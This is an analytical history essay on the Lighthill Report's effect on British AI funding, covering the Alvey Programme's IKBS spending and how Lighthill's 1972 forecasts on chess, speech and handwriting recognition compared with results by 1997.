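The best-known account of the Lighthill Report's effects is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to the textbook, the British government decided, on the basis of the report, to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

The Council supported AI at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex after 1973. Logic programming also spread to Imperial College London when Robert Kowalski moved there from Edinburgh in the mid-1970s. The record contains no government order to end AI research at other universities. The Council's committees decided on each proposal separately, so the same university could be refused a grant for robotics and receive one for language or vision.

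The claim also exaggerates how much there was to close. Cane listed AI groups at only three universities in June 1973, and all three continued. Aberdeen had lost its grant in 1972. Because the field was small and concentrated in a few places, it is easy to mistake for the remains of a larger one.

### How far the report caused the decline

The Chilton account describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the Council itself, lasting almost a decade. The sociologist James Fleck found a partial shift of resources. Both descriptions can be true, because researchers could keep winning modest grants while everyone concerned assumed that a large proposal would fail. Fleck's description fits the grant record better, but the Chilton account helps explain why no second AI centre like Edinburgh's emerged.

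The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* treats the report as a turning point, ending the first of its four periods with the report's publication. Hammond wrote that Edinburgh's funding had been cut in May 1973, partly because of Lighthill's criticisms of AI in general and of the Edinburgh project in particular. Because the published text left out his comments on British groups, any influence from his criticisms of the Edinburgh project must have come from the private version. The Council had held that version for more than a year, so Lighthill could have strongly influenced the decision even though it came only weeks after publication.

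It is harder to say whether the Council would have renewed Michie's grant without Lighthill. The worries that Bushell describes had already led the Council to commission the review, and they could also have led it to refuse the grant. Flowers explained in his introduction to the symposium that he had not thought it possible to assemble a dispassionate group of experts, the Council's usual method. Edinburgh's quarrels gave a cautious committee another reason to hesitate, and Longuet-Higgins had publicly questioned the case for robots.

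General spending cuts probably limited the Council's later funding of AI, though they cannot explain its decisions of 1972 and 1973. In the mid-1970s the Council had to save £8 million because the pound had fallen against the Swiss franc, which the Council used to pay Britain's share of the CERN physics laboratory. That was sixteen times the sum recommended for machine intelligence. A new AI centre would then have been difficult to finance even if Lighthill had praised the field.

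The report gave the Council a respectable argument against general-purpose robots, which most likely made it easier to act on an existing reluctance to fund them. It probably also discouraged ambitious proposals for years. The report may or may not explain the loss at Aberdeen, but it did not prevent the grants to Essex and Sussex.

The report's influence in the United States is even more doubtful. Hammond found American researchers worried that administrators would use it to justify cuts, and they told him that ARPA was already becoming nervous about basic research. The agency had had reason to be nervous since 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to have a direct military purpose. Lighthill may have given American officials a convenient quotation, but their budgets were under pressure before his report appeared.

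## The return of large-scale funding and the record of the 1973 forecasts

Large-scale public funding for AI returned to Britain in 1983 under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), which a group of leading AI academics had chosen around 1981. According to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), they wanted to escape the taint of the Lighthill Report and found "expert systems", the fashionable term for programs that apply a specialist's rules, too loose. IKBS covered vision, speech and natural language as well as stored expertise, so it grouped several kinds of work that Lighthill had expected to separate.

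### From Tokyo to the Alvey Programme

Fear of Japan did more to restore funding than any new scientific argument. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with sixty-one people, traces the new programme to a conference in Tokyo and to the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), as the Council was now called. At the conference, in October 1981, the Japanese presented their Fifth Generation project, a plan for computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge. Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski had already urged SERC to lead a British effort in the same area. In January 1982 a workshop at Abingdon proposed a national computing programme that put intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS) first.

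The government then set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee agreed with the workshop that IKBS needed ten years of research, but no longer ranked it first. Keliher found that IKBS had few champions in private companies. Since Lighthill's report, people had tended to regard AI as a fanciful subject with little commercial future, and it took the Japanese project and a large American military programme to change their minds.

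SERC also made its own enquiries, holding a research area review meeting on IKBS in September 1982. It accepted the findings, which, according to Chilton Computing, became the IKBS part of the Alvey Programme. In October Roger Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a report on British AI research. Their recommendations included what Agar quotes as a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Both men worked at Cambridge, and Lighthill had thanked both in 1972, so they already knew the dispute. But Needham had no record of favouring Edinburgh, which gives the recommendation some weight.

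Ministers announced the programme in April 1983. In their statement, recorded in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, they accepted the committee's four areas of research: software engineering, very large scale integration (packing far more circuits onto a microchip), man–machine interfaces and IKBS. They rejected the committee's advice that the state pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. The government would pay at most half, explaining in Hansard (1984) that companies paying only 10 per cent would not be committed enough and that the work could lose touch with what industry needed.

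### How much of Alvey was AI

Alvey was to cost about £350 million over five years, some £200 million of it from the government. Most of the money went on microchips and software, so Alvey's budget, the figure people usually quote for the revival of British AI, greatly overstates what AI received. Keliher gives the following breakdown, in millions of pounds.

| Area | Recommended in 1982 | Total by June 1987 | Government share |
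|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips and their design | 115 | 132 | 74 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 | 33 |
| Large demonstration projects | 58 | 43 | 26 |
| Man–machine interfaces | 44 | 48 | 32 |
| IKBS | 26 | 51 | 33 |
| Networks and infrastructure | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Education | 20 | – | – |
| **Total** | **352** | **333** | **202** |

IKBS accounted for about 15 per cent of the total. The £51 million is partly guesswork, because Keliher's table assumes that companies matched the government's contribution, and there was no way to check this. The government's £33 million is more reliable. Other parts of the programme included a little more AI. The interface programme put about £14 million into computer vision and speech, and some of the demonstration projects used IKBS methods.

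Still, the £33 million for IKBS was far more than the roughly £500,000 that the Council's computer scientists had recommended for machine intelligence in 1972. Even after prices had risen more than fourfold, it was worth about fifteen times as much in real terms. The money took time to arrive. According to Hansard (1985), SERC spent only £6 million on all its Alvey work in 1984–85 and budgeted £11.4 million for the following year.

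Imperial College had eighteen IKBS projects, the most of any institution, followed by Edinburgh with fourteen and Sussex with ten. Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main centres in 1973, so the modest grants of the 1970s had sustained groups that could use larger grants when they came. POPLOG, a set of tools for writing software developed at Sussex, predated Alvey and was already on sale. A company called Systems Designers eventually licensed it to more than 600 sites.

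The shortage of people in industry was harder to fix. Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey, complained in November 1984 that companies were doing too little IKBS research for the programme to work with. Of 103 projects, 49 involved only academics. Alvey paid for a "journeyman" scheme that sent company staff to Imperial College or the Turing Institute in Glasgow for six months to learn IKBS. By May 1987, 36 people had been through it. An official told Keliher that British researchers still bought American software for representing knowledge, although he thought British work on computer architecture was as good as anything in the United States.

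### Lighthill on the new programme

John Kingman, the mathematician who chaired SERC, wrote to Lighthill in October 1982. In his reply of 17 November, Lighthill approved of Alvey because it linked AI directly to industry, a position consistent with his survey. He still had no patience with people who wanted to link AI to the study of the brain. In a passage that Agar quotes, he accused them of wanting AI to "dabble in the neurosciences", which were prospering, at the expense of struggling British industry.

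Lighthill also claimed some credit for Edinburgh's recovery. He told Kingman that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI there, and had allowed the main work to go on satisfactorily while Michie "moved to the sidelines". His claim has some merit, because the new department did good work and no longer had to settle quarrels between Michie and his colleagues. But Lighthill was judging the effects of his own report, and Michie did not stay on the sidelines for long. He helped found the Turing Institute, where Alvey sent its journeymen.

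### What Lighthill had forecast

Lighthill's survey looked twenty-five years ahead, to about 1997. He wrote that anything after the end of the century was too uncertain to mention or to use as a basis for decisions about research. Within the twenty-five years, he expected substantial progress in advanced automation (category A) and in computer models of the brain and mind (category C). Policy@Manchester therefore misreads him when it says he placed AI's real benefits at least twenty-five years away.

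Lighthill predicted that category B, the general-purpose work between categories A and C, would lose prestige and then funding, while success tied other researchers ever more closely to engineers or psychologists. He called the resulting split of AI "fission". He based this forecast on computer-aided design, where general research came first and individual industries later developed their own specialised systems.

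Most of this forecasts how researchers would organise themselves, and little of it predicts what machines could do by a given year. He did report, with evident agreement, that nobody should expect a highly general system to learn from and manage a large body of knowledge before 2000. He also made several strong remarks about the state of the art in 1972, which can fairly be compared with the state of the art in 1997.

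### Chess

In 1972 the best chess programs played at the level of county club players, and masters beat them easily. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5.

Lighthill had not said that a computer would never beat the world champion. He thought that people supplied the knowledge in a chess program and the computer supplied only the speed, which fits Deep Blue rather well. Its designers worked with grandmasters on a scoring formula that took account of thousands of features, and special chips let the machine examine about 200 million positions a second. But Lighthill underestimated how much speed could achieve. The combinatorial explosion meant that each extra step of look-ahead took much more computation, but the designers needed only enough steps to beat one man, and by 1997 their machine was fast enough to search that far.

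Lighthill's caution about general intelligence held up. Deep Blue could only play chess, and would have needed a new program to play draughts.

### Speech and handwriting

Lighthill's remarks on speech recognition look less accurate in hindsight. He wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that programs that learned from one speaker after another seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

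For a while, Alvey's own attempt at the problem seemed to prove him right. The electronics company Plessey led a £7.5 million project to build a word processor that took dictation. Its researchers assembled a vocabulary of 5,000 words and were aiming for more than 20,000 by 1989, but Plessey gave up in 1987. According to a report that Keliher quotes, the company could not raise enough money in the City, and it also blamed its weak marketing and the lack of a powerful enough computer.

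Ten years later a customer could buy such a program in a shop. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, let people dictate to an ordinary personal computer at a normal speaking pace. Dictation programs of this kind look for the sequence of words *W* that best explains the sounds *S*, by making this product as large as possible:

*P*(*S* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds, which the program's makers estimate from recordings. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which they estimate from large amounts of text. "Write" and "right" sound the same, so the first term is the same for both. But if "write" follows "please" a hundred times as often as "right" does, the program will calculate that "please write" is a hundred times as likely as "please right".

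With 20,000 words to choose from, a speech recognition program faces about 10^43 possible ten-word sentences. It avoids this combinatorial explosion by discarding most of them as it goes. If the probability of each word depends only on the word before it, then of all the sequences that end in "write" at a given moment, only the most probable can be part of the best answer, so the program can discard the rest. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the sentence. Researchers developed this method without having to write down what a human listener knows about the subject under discussion, the kind of knowledge Lighthill thought essential.

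Lighthill had also said that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". From June 1996, American banks used a system that read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. The system was built around a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, which Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T had trained on examples of handwriting that people had labelled. The task was still narrow, since an amount of money contains few kinds of character and has to make sense as a sum. No machine of the time could read a page of hurried notes.

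Lighthill would have put both systems in category A, and he could reasonably have counted them as successes for people who stuck to a practical problem. But the methods were fairly general. Very similar mathematics worked for both speech and handwriting, and the programs improved mainly by learning from more examples. Lighthill had thought that efficient learning would remain elusive, and in 1997 this was the weakest part of his survey.

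### Prestige and money

Later funding only partly matched Lighthill's forecasts. The Alvey Programme funded language, logic and vision as one subject only ten years after he predicted that general-purpose work would lose support. But the funding was meant to lead to industrial products, much as he would have wished, and few of the projects involved general-purpose robots.

By the 1990s the trend in Britain was perhaps closer to Lighthill's forecast. Tech Monitor describes a £13 million government-backed programme, due to run until the end of 1996, that was meant to get business software designers to use knowledge-based techniques as standard tools. It consisted of eight collaborative projects, and the Department of Trade and Industry contributed £3.7 million. The programme closely fits Lighthill's category A, but it cannot represent all British funding, and there seems to be no continuous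 series of AI spending for either these years or the 1970s.

Closeness to the market did not protect AI, which is harder to reconcile with Lighthill's views. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Sparck Jones and Lam debated in 1990 why AI had made so little progress. Lam, who broadly defended Lighthill, cited a *Wall Street Journal* article from that July. Market researchers had once predicted that AI sales in the United States would reach $4 billion a year by 1990, but the estimates had since fallen to hundreds of millions at most. An American newsletter was already calling the downturn an "AI winter". The companies in trouble sold applications, so this time the commercial end of the field was losing prestige and money.

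Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought that critics expected too much from too few people. Her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Lam replied that molecular biology had attracted so many because it had produced results, and he would not accept Lighthill's report as an excuse for AI. He conceded that nobody could test whether AI would have thrived without the report. I think Sparck Jones had the stronger argument only on the narrower point that a small field will progress slowly, since the shortage of AI students could be a result of poor progress as easily as a cause.

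### Did AI split apart?

In 1986 Lighthill told *Machine Intelligence News* that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a decent case at the time. AI's commercial successes were expert systems, which worked because their builders had collected detailed knowledge of one subject, and the Alvey programme was paying universities to work with industry.

The sociologist James Fleck disagreed about the field as a whole, and thought that AI had kept its coherence and spread into other fields. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie more bluntly denied that events had borne out the forecast, and accused Lighthill of having forced a "shotgun divorce" between the people who studied the mind and the people who built knowledge-based programs. That charge is awkward to combine with Fleck's view, because if Lighthill's report caused the separation in Britain, some of his forecast came true there,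 if only because he had made it.

By 1997 the evidence favoured Fleck. Specialists in vision, speech and language still borrowed one another's methods, and students could learn the whole subject from a single textbook, although the specialists also had their own conferences, which looks like the beginning of fission. In 1998 Edinburgh combined artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science in one School of Informatics, twenty-four years after it had broken up the School that Michie and Longuet-Higgins shared.

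### The position in 2026

Britain's public research budget is now far larger, but its headline totals are as easy to misread as Alvey's. The law firm Ward Hadaway lists £38.6 billion for UK Research and Innovation, which now oversees the research councils, but that sum has to cover every subject from medicine to history. The firm also lists £240 million for the government's AI Security Institute. General-purpose models can now converse, translate, write software and prove new theorems, so general methods can no longer be called unproductive. The models do depend on an enormous quantity of human writing, as Lighthill might have pointed out, but they learn from it without anyone having to program in the knowledge subject by subject. These developments came well after 2000, and Lighthill had declined to forecast beyond that year.
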